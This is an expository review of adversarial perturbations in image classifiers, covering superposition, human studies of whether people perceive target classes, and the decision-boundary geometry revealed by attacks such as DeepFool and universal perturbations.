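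Newer work suggests that many perturbations without useful features could exist. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* describes starting from random noise and changing it until CLIP matched it to a text such as "a photo of a bedroom" with a similarity of at least 0.6. Real photographs usually score only about 0.3 with simple descriptions. The resulting images varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, while real photographs of such scenes varied in about 20. Replacing the description with a string of random letters gave about the same number of dimensions. CLIP can therefore give an image a very high score even when the text gives it no object to depict.

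### Features that share neurons

Research from 2025 and 2026 offers an explanation for why even a perturbation with real class information can look like noise. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions (superposition). The features' directions then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others (interference).

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small artificial networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed, but expressed hesitation about applying this to real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025) took the idea further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.05. Activating each by only 0.1 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to "cat". The perturbation is then a sum of many faint patterns unrelated to cats, which would look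 like noise.

Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to store more of them, which generally made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training made the networks harder to attack and also led them to store fewer features.

For real networks, the evidence is less direct. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which break down a layer's activity into a limited number of active features, on ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average, compared with 351 after an iterated attack and 128 after a one-step attack. The increase under the iterated attack is what one would expect if it works through many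 features at once, but it could also partly reflect how an autoencoder responds to any unfamiliar input, since they compared attacked images only with clean ones. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control.

Stevinson and colleagues, whose truck example showed side effects on "horse" and "ship", also derived what the perturbation should look like in a simpler case. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network squeezes this evidence into fewer dimensions than there are classes. If w_i is the direction for class i, s the source and t the target, the best L2 attack changes the evidence for class i in proportion to

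w_i · (w_t − w_s).

For example, the directions might all have length 1, with an overlap of 0.2 between the source and target. A third class might overlap with the target by 0.4 and with the source by −0.3. The changes are then +0.8 for the target, −0.8 for the source and +0.7 for the third class. The perturbation contains almost as much of the third class as of the target, although the attack did not target the third class. If all the directions were at right angles, the change for the third class would be zero.

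Attacks found by projected gradient descent matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The similarity for random directions was about 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer.

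The arrangement of the directions also determined how often attacks transferred between networks. With unrelated inputs, each network arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks worked on another network. When correlations in the training data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% did. This could connect interference with the relabelling experiment, since a new network should learn more from a perturbation if it combines features the same way the attacked network does. Repeating that experiment on networks with similar and different arrangements would test the idea.

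Stevinson and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in vision transformers without a deliberately narrow layer. Increasing the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 reduced the number of dimensions the network mainly used from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay made the templates of linear classifiers easier to read, but in these transformers it seems to mix the classes together.

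They claim that interference is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that every adversarial example depends on it. Their account implies that perturbations should look more like their targets when a network's features overlap less. This fits the recognisable patterns from adversarially trained classifiers. But their tests on image classifiers measured how a perturbation changed each class's logit, and a perturbation that changes only the source and target logits could still look like noise to a person.

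## Can people see the target class in a perturbation?

Researchers have tested people in three ways: showing them a perturbation alone and asking what it depicts, asking them to guess a classifier's label from a short list, and asking them to judge the whole attacked image for themselves. Success in one test doesn't imply success in another. A person may see only noise in a perturbation and still find the attacked photograph slightly more cat-like, or may guess "volcano" from a list just because the picture is orange.

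### Naming the class from the perturbation alone

Menn and colleagues measured 80.7% accuracy for recognising the source class in averaged, untargeted perturbations. Nobody seems to have run a similar test of whether people can name the target class of a targeted perturbation.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, came closest to testing this by using images with no underlying photograph. They started from random pixels and ran a targeted gradient attack until AlexNet or ResNet-18 assigned the target class more than 99% confidence. They then showed 200 people three of these images at a time, beside five real photographs of one target class, and asked which image contained that object. People did no better than the one-in-three chance rate with either network's images, and they identified no individual image significantly more often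 than chance.

The random starting pixels may have hidden part of the pattern, so this wasn't quite a test of the perturbation alone. The result is still good evidence that a plain attack on an ordinary network can bring the network's confidence in a class close to 100% without producing anything people recognise.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a network had given an image. They ran eight experiments, seven with 200 people and one with 400, and each image stayed on screen until the person answered. Some of the images were "fooling images", abstract patterns that other researchers had evolved by computer until a network confidently labelled them as objects. The rest were altered handwritten digits, photographs with small patches made by Karmon and colleagues, and computer-generated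 objects with adversarial textures. The patches and textures each had a target class.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people did better than chance, which was between 81% and 98% in every experiment. Dujmović and colleagues used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the network on average:

| Images | Options | Chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% |
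| Fooling images | Network's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Fooling images | 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% |
| Fooling images like television static | Eight images for one label | 12.5% | 29.0% |
| Altered digits | Nine digits | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| Photographs with a patch | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 73.5% |
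| Objects with adversarial textures | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 59.6% |

The two measures differ so much because a person with 48 images and 48 labels needed only two matches to count as better than chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people who had exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded people would "agree" with the network by this measure. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on half of the images.

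Dujmović and colleagues then tested how much the answer options matter, using ten of the fooling images with four labels each. The network labelled one image, which contained a bright orange curve, "volcano". The competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", objects that can also have a glowing curve. When the competing labels were chosen this way, 100 people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Another 100 people, who saw the network's label alongside three random ones, agreed 49.8% of the time.

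Agreement also depended on the choice of image. For the same ten classes, agreement was well above chance on images that an earlier group had picked as most like the class, and below chance on those picked as least like it. The network was equally confident about both sets.

Agreement between networks didn't help people much either. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 fooling images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People chose that label more often than chance when the other options were random, but slightly less often than chance when the other options came from labels that 20 other people had written for the image. The second result means that people preferred a different description, but the image could still contain some features of the network's class.

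All of these patterns were large enough to see. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in the famous altered panda image, even if they had only two labels to choose from.

### Judging the whole image

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people images with targeted perturbations for 63 to 71 milliseconds each. A rapid series of high-contrast patterns followed each image to limit further visual processing. People chose between two classes, such as cat and dog, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers computed each perturbation on ten networks at once, with an added layer that imitated the blurring of the eye, and let each pixel value change by at most 32 levels (the L-infinity budget).

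As a control, they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, which keeps its size and statistics but breaks its alignment with the object. People made more errors with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one, by roughly 4 to 9 percentage points according to a later analysis in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023).

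The upside-down control rules out a general loss of image quality, but an upright perturbation could still hide parts of the object that people need to see. When 50 people did the cat and dog task without a time limit, they made errors on 13.5% of the images with the upright perturbation and 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hidden detail may therefore explain some of the original effect.

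Another condition from Elsayed and colleagues is better evidence that the target matters. They perturbed a picture of something else, such as an airplane, towards "dog" or "cat" and asked people which of the two animals it showed. People chose the target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes tested. If the perturbation only hid parts of the airplane, people would have no reason to choose the targeted animal over the other.

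Elsayed and colleagues also published a picture of a cat that looks more like a dog as the number of attacked networks rises from one to ten. It is only one picture, and the cat already looked rather like a dog, but it fits the evidence that averaging over networks brings out shared features.

Veerabadran and colleagues went on to test budgets of 2 to 16 levels with no time limit. In each trial, people saw two perturbed versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. If the perturbations had no effect, people would choose the predicted version half the time. The table uses "cat" and "truck" as example classes, and the last column gives 95% confidence intervals across all four budgets:

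| The two versions | People | Chose the predicted version |
|---|---|---|
| A cat perturbed to be more cat-like or less cat-like to the networks | 389 | 53% to 55% |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", with the perturbation as computed or mirrored | 396 | 55% to 57% |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | 389 | 55% to 57% |

The comparison between two targets is the most convincing evidence. People saw the same pair of images, but their choices depended on whether they were asked about cats or trucks. If they had just preferred the sharper or less damaged image, they would have chosen the same one for both questions.

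A mirrored perturbation is a less suitable control for finding target features, because if a perturbation depicts a cat, its mirror image does too and could also make the control image more cat-like. Mirroring mainly tests whether the perturbation has to line up with the photograph.

The effect on people was real but small. At a budget of 2, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time in the two-target comparison, while a network not used in the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. Even at a budget of 16, people made few errors when classifying a single attacked image. They could therefore judge one image of an omelette to be slightly more cat-like than another without mistaking either for a cat.

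Veerabadran and colleagues computed these perturbations on six networks and over random rotations, shifts and changes of size, all of which tend to bring out target features. Their results therefore don't show that an ordinary perturbation from one network would affect people in the same way.

In another experiment, 396 people compared perturbations from vision transformers and convolutional networks, with the same target and a budget of 16. They chose the transformers' version as more like the target about 60% to 63% of the time. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the version with stronger edges. But nobody asked them about a class that neither attack had targeted, so they may have preferred visible structure of any kind. In separate two-target comparisons for each type of network, the results were 52.5% for transformers and 51.5% for convolutional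 networks, which was not a reliable difference.

### Perturbations from robust classifiers

Perturbations made with adversarially trained classifiers have a much larger effect on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people images for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The largest perturbations in their main comparison had an L2 norm of 30, which is about 20 levels per colour value if spread evenly.

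An untargeted attack on a robust ResNet-50 stopped people from reporting the original animal about 90% of the time. A targeted attack led them to choose the target about 60% of the time. The targeted rate is lower partly because only one of the eight other animals counts as a success.

Targeted perturbations of the same size from an ordinary ResNet-50 did not make people choose the target. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target, within the same size limit, also had almost no effect. These controls rule out general damage to the image and simple blending as explanations. In follow-up tests of the untargeted attack, viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the disruption doesn't depend on a very short glance.

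Gaziv and colleagues also started some targeted attacks from random noise. People chose the target from nine options 70% of the time, although the images for some classes were often unconvincing. With so few options, people can choose the best match without seeing the animal.

Robust classifiers don't divide images into classes the way people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched an image generator for pictures that two robust classifiers confidently labelled differently, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit, with ten of them judging each of the 1,008 pictures. The four classifiers used in the search agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. A person's answer matched the majority vote of the other nine viewers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

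Exactly one classifier in each pair agreed with whatever a person chose, so the average for the four classifiers had to be 50%. Only the differences between them are informative, and none of the four did clearly better than the others. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that were not used in the search. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

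The study doesn't contradict the results of Gaziv and colleagues, because its pictures came from a generator rather than from small changes to photographs. Adversarial training only controls a classifier's answers close to its training images, so a robust classifier can guide an attack toward changes that people notice and still be confident about pictures that people classify differently.

### Captions and a fair test

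Many published pictures of perturbations have captions that name the target, which makes it easier to see. Zhou and Firestone note that some adversarial images "make sense" once people know the machine's label. A caption encourages readers to look for one object and overlook others. An orange curve could belong to a volcano, a lighter or a table lamp, but someone who reads "volcano" under it has no reason to think of the lighter or the lamp.

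A fair test would use a random sample of perturbations rather than the clearest examples, and display them all at the same scale. People who don't know the targets would write down anything they see before choosing from a list. The list should include the source class, classes similar to the target, and labels that other people have suggested for the same picture.

It should also have a "cannot tell" option, as in the protocol from *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. In that protocol, no one sees the same photograph at two perturbation strengths, so people can't use a clearer version to identify a heavily altered one.

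*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that asked 330 people whether images had been altered, with perturbation budgets of 1 to 8 levels. Someone could do well on this task by spotting unusual grain without recognising any class, so the survey doesn't show whether people can see the target class in a perturbation.

Each targeted perturbation also needs controls of the same size: an untargeted perturbation of the same photograph, random noise, and a perturbation aimed at another class on the list. Suppose the list has ten labels and people answer "dog" for 30% of the perturbations aimed at "dog", which is three times the chance level. If they also answer "dog" for 28% of the perturbations aimed at other classes, the target accounts for only two percentage points of that 30%.

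Two perturbations with the same norm can damage a photograph by different amounts. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, a second network still recognised about 49% of heavily attacked CIFAR-10 images, but only about 15% of images with random noise of the same L2 norm. That attack was designed to preserve the first network's original label, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary attacks. Tests of whole images should therefore also measure how well people can recognise the original object under each control.

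## What do the patterns show about decision boundaries?

A perturbation that changes a classifier's label has crossed at least one decision boundary, so its length is an upper limit on the distance from the photograph to the nearest boundary. It is a good estimate of that distance only if the attack searched for the shortest way across.

### Estimating the distance

Let y be the classifier's label for an image and t any other class. The gap between their logits is z(y) − z(t), and the two classes tie where this gap is zero. A small perturbation δ shrinks the gap by about (∇z(t) − ∇z(y)) · δ. Among all perturbations with the same L2 norm, the most effective one points along ∇z(t) − ∇z(y), and it shrinks the gap by its own length times the length of that vector. Closing the gap completely therefore takes a perturbation of about this length:

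distance to class t ≈ (z(y) − z(t)) / ‖∇z(t) − ∇z(y)‖

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives this formula for linear classifiers, where it is exact, and uses it as an estimate for deep networks.

Suppose that rival A has a logit gap of 4 and a gradient difference with a norm of 20, while rival B has a gap of 6 and a norm of 12. The boundary with A is then about 4/20 = 0.2 away, and the boundary with B about 6/12 = 0.5 away. For a 224 by 224 pixel image with values from 0 to 1, these distances amount to average changes of only 0.13 and 0.33 levels out of 255. An untargeted attack that minimizes the change will cross into A. With an L2 budget of 0.3, it would succeed, but a targeted attack towards B would fail.

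Even a length of 0.5 may not be enough to reach B, because B has to beat A as well as y. Suppose the directions towards A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A step of 0.5 straight towards B makes B tie with y, but it puts A ahead of both by 1, so the classifier outputs A. If the attack continues in a straight line, B ties with A only at a length of 1.0. By also subtracting a little of A's gradient, the attack can reach B at about 0.503. The best targeted perturbation can therefore contain a faint negative of the pattern for a class that is neither the source nor the target.

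The nearest rival class may also be improbable. A class with a gap of 9 and a norm of 60 is only 0.15 away, although its probability is only 1/148 of A's. DeepFool would move the photograph towards this class. An untargeted cross-entropy attack would start towards A instead, because it weights each class by its probability, which makes A's part of the first step about 50 times as long as this class's. Two untargeted attacks on the same photograph can therefore add features of different classes.

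The choice of norm can also change which class is nearest. Under L-infinity, the distance to a class is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference. If A's gradient difference is 10 at four pixel values and zero elsewhere, its L2 norm is 20 and its sum is 40, so A is 0.1 away. If B's is spread evenly over all 150,528 values, its sum is about 4,660, so B is 0.0013 away. B is therefore nearer under L-infinity, even though A is nearer under L2.

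In a deep network, the gradients change as the image changes, so DeepFool re-estimates the distances to the boundaries after every step until the label changes. It comes much closer to the shortest perturbation than the one-step sign method does, though it doesn't always find it. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool perturbations averaged 0.19% of the photograph's L2 norm, compared with 4.7% for sign perturbations just large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images. Judged by the sign method, the boundary would have seemed about 25 times as far away, partly because one value of ε had to work for most of the images.

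### One crossing point and the region beyond

The smallest L2 perturbation meets the decision boundary at a right angle, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) note in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. If it met a flat boundary at a slant, part of it would run along the boundary, and the attacker could leave that part out. A picture of the smallest perturbation therefore shows the direction across the boundary at one point. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, the boundary extends from that point in 150,527 other directions. The picture doesn't show whether the boundary curves in any of them, or where it lies near other photographs.

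Perturbations that stop just past the boundary are also fragile. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) computed DeepFool perturbations for AlexNet, then shrank the attacked images from 227 to 200 pixels on each side and enlarged them again. The share of images with a changed label fell from 100% to 33%. When they doubled the length of the perturbations, the share after resizing rose to 77%.

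Many published perturbations go far past the decision boundary. If no other class matters, a 99% probability requires the target's logit to lead by 4.6, and 99.99% requires a lead of 9.2. If B's gradient difference kept its norm of 12, reaching those leads would require moving another 0.38 or 0.77 past the boundary, which is 0.5 from the original input. More than half of a perturbation with 99.99% confidence could then come from steps taken inside the target's region.

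In a deep network, the gradients can change after an attack crosses the decision boundary, so the features that people recognise in the final picture may have played no part in the crossing. An attacker could check this by saving the perturbation when the label first changes and plotting what the later steps add separately.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that a picture of a logit's gradient can also change while the decision boundary stays the same. Adding any function g(x) of the input image to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of each softmax fraction by e^(g(x)), which cancels out. All probabilities and labels stay the same, but the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g(x).

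Suppose that at one pixel, the gradient of the true class's logit is 2 and that of the target's is 5. If we add g to every logit and ∇g is 100 at that pixel, the gradients become 102 and 105. A picture of the target's gradient would then mostly show ∇g, but the difference between the two gradients is still 3. The cross-entropy gradient doesn't change either, because it subtracts one logit's gradient from an average over all of them, so ∇g cancels.

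*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this vulnerability in a VGG19 altered without changing its probabilities. Heatmaps highlight the parts of an image that matter most for a label. In the altered model, heatmaps computed from raw logits tended to highlight the upper left corner whatever the class, while those computed from probabilities did not change.

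The choice of loss therefore matters for adversarial attacks. An attack that only raises the target's raw logit could produce a pattern of whatever g responds to and raise all the logits together without getting any closer to the boundary. DeepFool avoids this because it uses logit differences. Karmon and colleagues' small-patch attack also avoids it because it raises the target's logit and lowers the source's.

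Such a shared function doesn't change the cross-entropy, so ordinary training doesn't rule it out. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore asked why the logit gradients of ordinary networks have any recognisable structure. They suggest that a class's logit also roughly measures how common an image is among real images of that class, so raising the logit would make the image more typical.

To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used a technique called score matching to make the logits better measures of this kind, and a reversed version to make them worse. They then raised one logit at a time, starting from random pixels, and gave the resulting images to a separate classifier:

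| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised by the separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

These networks were about equally accurate but produced very different images, so accuracy alone doesn't explain good images. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a shared function, though, because the four networks also have different decision boundaries. Generating the images again from logit differences would help separate the two effects. The gradient penalty gave the most recognisable images without any score matching. This surprised Srinivas and Fleuret, but it fits the later explanation that such penalties remove the off-surface part of the gradient.

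A weakness of cross-entropy gradients is that they can differ greatly between two classifiers with almost the same losses. For example, Srinivas and Fleuret add a very fine ripple, ε · sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, this changes the loss by at most 0.001, but it can change the gradient at each pixel by as much as 10. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image should remove most of the ripple's effect, because the copies fall on different parts of the ripple.

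### Do perturbation lengths reveal the shape of a class?

Akhtar and colleagues used the lengths of their perturbations to draw conclusions about the regions that a network assigns to different classes. They took five classes of vehicle and computed perturbations that made MobileNet-V2 label photographs of one class as another. There was no size limit, and each attack ran until a single perturbation worked on 95% of the 965 training photographs of the source class. The table gives the average L2 norm over three runs, with pixel values from 0 to 255:

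| Source class | To space shuttle | To steam locomotive | To airship | To school bus | To lifeboat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle | – | 4,364 | 4,118 | 4,679 | 5,039 |
| Steam locomotive | 5,407 | – | 4,955 | 5,845 | 5,680 |
| Airship | 3,586 | 3,993 | – | 3,930 | 3,938 |
| School bus | 7,449 | 6,323 | 6,587 | – | 5,977 |
| Lifeboat | 5,200 | 5,173 | 5,122 | 5,691 | – |

Turning school buses into space shuttles took a perturbation with a norm of 7,449, while the reverse took 4,679. The runs differed by only about 200, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that the airship region is like a blob, which lets most airships move together towards other classes, while the school bus region is relatively flat and spread out.

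However, these norms are not distances to a boundary. On the same pixel scale, Jetley and colleagues measured an average norm of about 64 for DeepFool perturbations of single ImageNet photographs on AlexNet. The norms in the table are about 56 to 116 times as large. The networks differ, and DeepFool can choose the nearest class, but most of the gap probably comes from requiring one perturbation to work on hundreds of photographs.

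Suppose, for example, that 900 photographs are each at a distance of 1 from a flat piece of the decision boundary, and that the shortest paths to the boundary are all at right angles to one another. A single perturbation that moves all 900 across the boundary then needs a norm of √900 = 30. If the paths all had the same direction, a norm of 1 would be enough. A large norm can therefore mean that the photographs of a class are varied, even if the boundary is close to each of them.

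The table fits this explanation quite well. Averaged over targets, the norm ranges from 3,862 for airships to 6,584 for school buses, but averaged over sources, it ranges only from 4,963 to 5,411. The norm therefore depends much more on the source class than on the target class.

The norms are also harder to interpret because the algorithm does not minimize the perturbation's size, and part of each step is meant to keep the labels of other classes from changing. A better test would estimate each photograph's distance to the boundary separately, in both directions. If individual school buses were also unusually far from the space shuttle boundary, that would lend some support to the hypothesis of Akhtar and colleagues.

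They also recorded the most common wrong label at each stage of six of these attacks. Most of the intermediate labels were other means of transport, so they concluded that classes with similar meanings have neighbouring regions. This is plausible, but the sources and targets were all vehicles, so an attack between them would probably raise the logits of other vehicles on the way. The intermediate labels also describe only the route one algorithm took, and another route could pass through different classes.

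When the target was the school bus, some intermediate labels were unrelated to transport. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to the same spread-out region. The norms are weak evidence for such a region, so the two observations support each other less than they seem to.

### Curved boundaries or features?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used the geometry of decision boundaries to explain why a universal perturbation works on so many photographs. They first considered boundaries that are flat near each photograph. One perturbation can cross many of these boundaries if the directions across them span relatively few dimensions. Its length then grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes, that number is at most 999, and its square root is about 32. For random noise, the corresponding figure is the square root of the number of pixel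 values, 150,528, or about 388.

In deep networks, the directions usually span more dimensions than there are classes, so flat boundaries alone don't explain why such small universal perturbations work. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore considered boundaries that curve around the photograph. For example, suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 13 and the photograph is inside it, 1 unit from the edge. A step parallel to the nearest part of the edge reaches the circle after 5 units, because the photograph is 12 units from the centre and 12² + 5² = 13². If the edge were a straight line, a step parallel to it would never cross it. A direction in which the boundary curves around most photographs can therefore serve as a universal perturbation.

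They tested this on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 images. They measured the curvature of the boundary near 100 training images and found the directions in which it curved most on average. They then drew random perturbations from these directions and scaled them to a fifth of the norm that random noise needs to fool the network on most images. These perturbations changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images. The usual algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images.

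The random perturbations were almost at right angles to one another, with cosine similarities below 0.1. A picture of an untargeted universal perturbation therefore shows only one of many that would work, and details that change from one to the next can't be necessary for fooling the network.

Jetley and colleagues connected the curved directions to individual classes. For each class, they measured curvature along the boundary between that class and its nearest neighbours. Moving images along some of the most curved directions pushed them into the class and along others pushed them out, while the flat directions had almost no effect. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, adding a faint diamond-striped pattern to an image of a deer changed its label to "frog", and the pattern had much the same effect on other images.

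The stripes look nothing like a frog, and Jetley and colleagues describe such patterns as "devoid of a clear semantic link to the associated classes". A pattern can therefore push images towards one class even if a person can't connect it with that class. This could also explain why untargeted universal perturbations have dominant labels, since a perturbation made from a few such patterns would push most images into the few classes associated with them.

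Jetley and colleagues found that the frog pattern also worked when they subtracted it. In a linear classifier, subtracting a pattern has the opposite effect to adding it, but in these networks adding and subtracting often raised the class score about equally. They suggest this is partly because natural images with the same label can have opposite contrasts, such as a black bird and a white bird against a blue sky. If so, a faint photographic negative of an object doesn't always reduce the evidence for that object. To establish a masking effect, researchers have to measure the source class's logit as well as look at the picture.

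The directions in which the decision boundary curved most were also the ones the networks used to classify ordinary images. When Jetley and colleagues kept only a small number of these directions for each class in the images, many networks lost little accuracy. They also found that DeepFool, when restricted to a limited set of directions, needed only small perturbations if people could still recognise the object in an image reduced to those directions, and large ones if they couldn't. This agrees with the relabelling experiments, in which perturbations contained information that helped classify ordinary photographs.

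Zhang and colleagues accept the finding that universal perturbations behave like features of a class, but they explain it without using curvature. They concluded that the perturbations contain features of their own and attribute the effect to that content, whereas Jetley and colleagues attribute it to how the network responds along curved directions.

The two accounts are largely compatible, because a network's response to features determines its decision boundary. They differ more on what the perturbations should look like. Random mixtures of curved directions would resemble an object only by chance, but a perturbation that strengthens one class's features might resemble that class. This fits the published results, in which untargeted universal perturbations mostly look like textures and targeted ones sometimes show sea lions or ostriches.

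Universal perturbations can exist without curved decision boundaries. A linear classifier has only flat boundaries, but a large enough multiple of one class's template usually moves every image into that class. Jetley and colleagues got similar classification results from directions they extracted from a large set of DeepFool perturbations, without measuring curvature. However, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that random mixtures of smallest perturbations fooled LeNet less often than mixtures of curved directions. Curvature therefore seems to help an untargeted perturbation work on many images, but there is stronger evidence that networks share class-specific directions across images than that curvature causes their vulnerability.

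Measurements of boundary curvature are approximate. Networks built from units that output zero for negative inputs have boundaries made of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. As Jetley and colleagues explain, the studies estimate curvature by comparing gradients at nearby points, which treats the flat pieces as a smooth surface. The estimate can depend on how far apart those points are. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) adds that how easily a classifier is fooled on an image depends on the image's distance to the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape, although distance and shape seem to be related in neural networks.

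### Two-dimensional slices

A slice through the input space shows more of a decision boundary than a single perturbation can. Researchers make a slice by choosing two directions, moving the image by different amounts along each, and colouring every point by the label the network gives it.

Liu and colleagues made such slices around one photograph of an anemone fish, using the input gradient of VGG-16 as one direction and a random direction at right angles to it as the other. All five of their networks stopped predicting the correct label after a shorter distance along the gradient than along the random direction. The same was true moving backwards along the gradient, even though this should at first make the correct label more probable. Liu and colleagues think this happens because the gradient changes so much over larger distances.

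Only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels appeared in the slice, depending on the network. For at least 97.9% of possible targets, no point in the slice would have been a successful targeted attack. The first wrong label along the gradient was "orange" for all three ResNets.

The five networks' boundaries around the correct label also lined up well, although their gradients at the original photographs were almost at right angles to one another. Two networks can therefore have similar boundaries even when their perturbations look unrelated, so comparing only the perturbations would make the networks seem more different than they are. But the slice covers only two of about 150,000 dimensions, and its main direction came from one of the networks.

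For a targeted attack, Liu and colleagues used a perturbation computed on four of the networks. In that slice, the four networks' regions with the target label overlapped closely. ResNet-101, the network left out, also had a region with the target label, but it was much smaller. This fits the usual result that targeted perturbations transfer less easily than untargeted ones, and shows it geometrically, though it too comes from a single photograph.

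Slices through real photographs show the layout of decision regions over larger distances. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) made each slice pass through three CIFAR-10 images, such as an airplane, a frog and a bird. They chose real images because slices through images with shuffled pixels showed only a few smooth, featureless regions. Training seems to shape the boundaries mainly near natural images, so pictures that start from random pixels may reveal little about how a network separates photographs.

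To measure how far the boundaries depend on chance, they trained each type of network several times from different random starting points. They then compared the labels at 2,500 points in each of 500 slices:

| Network | Same label in two training runs | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.74% | 95.30% |
| VGG-19 | 80.92% | 93.13% |
| Vision transformer | 75.13% | 75.49% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.51% | 82.04% |

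Different types of convolutional network also had similar decision regions. The transformer and the MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention, had noticeably different regions. In one slice, both consistently had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked. Some of this difference could be due to lower accuracy, since the transformer was small and misclassified almost a quarter of the test images. Still, the curvature studies used convolutional networks designed before 2018, so their results may not apply to newer types of network.

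A network's boundaries can also depend heavily on its training run. Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images wrong labels and trained ResNets of different widths. A network just wide enough to memorise most of these labels had regions broken into many small pieces that changed from run to run. In much wider networks, the regions became smooth again. A perturbation made using a fragmented network could easily cross into a small region that no other network has.

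### Checking what a picture shows

Researchers have asked similar questions about feature visualisations, which are pictures made by changing an input until some part of a network responds strongly. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) is about how reliable they are. One way to make such a picture is to start from random pixels and raise a raw logit. Srinivas and Fleuret doubt that the result reveals much about how a classifier tells classes apart, because the logits can also contain information that has no effect on its decisions.

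The problems described above suggest several checks before anyone treats a perturbation as evidence about a decision boundary:

- **Restarts.** Run the attack again from different random points within the budget. Low similarity between pixels doesn't settle whether the pictures show the same features, so people who don't know the target should compare them.
- **Other losses.** Compare perturbations computed from the target's raw logit, from the difference between two logits and from cross-entropy. If an object appears only with the raw logit, it may come from something all the logits share.
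- **Other norms.** Compute the perturbation under both L2 and L-infinity budgets, and record which class each attack reaches. For an untargeted attack, a different picture may simply mean that another class is nearer under that norm.
- **Other models.** Train the same type of network again from a new starting point, then try a different type. If the pattern disappears after retraining, it was probably a quirk of one network. If it disappears only when the type of network changes, the architecture is a more likely cause.
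- **Unselected examples.** As in a fair test with human viewers, choose the examples at random. If 5 out of 100 perturbations resemble their targets and a paper prints only those 5, the resemblance will look universal.

Comparing models may give a useful result. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured the distance from images to models' decision boundaries in three kinds of direction: towards images of other classes, along adversarial perturbations and at random. The boundaries of two models were usually closer to each other than the images were to either of them. So if a pattern describes a boundary that both models share, it should also move images across the second model's boundary, perhaps after a small increase in strength.

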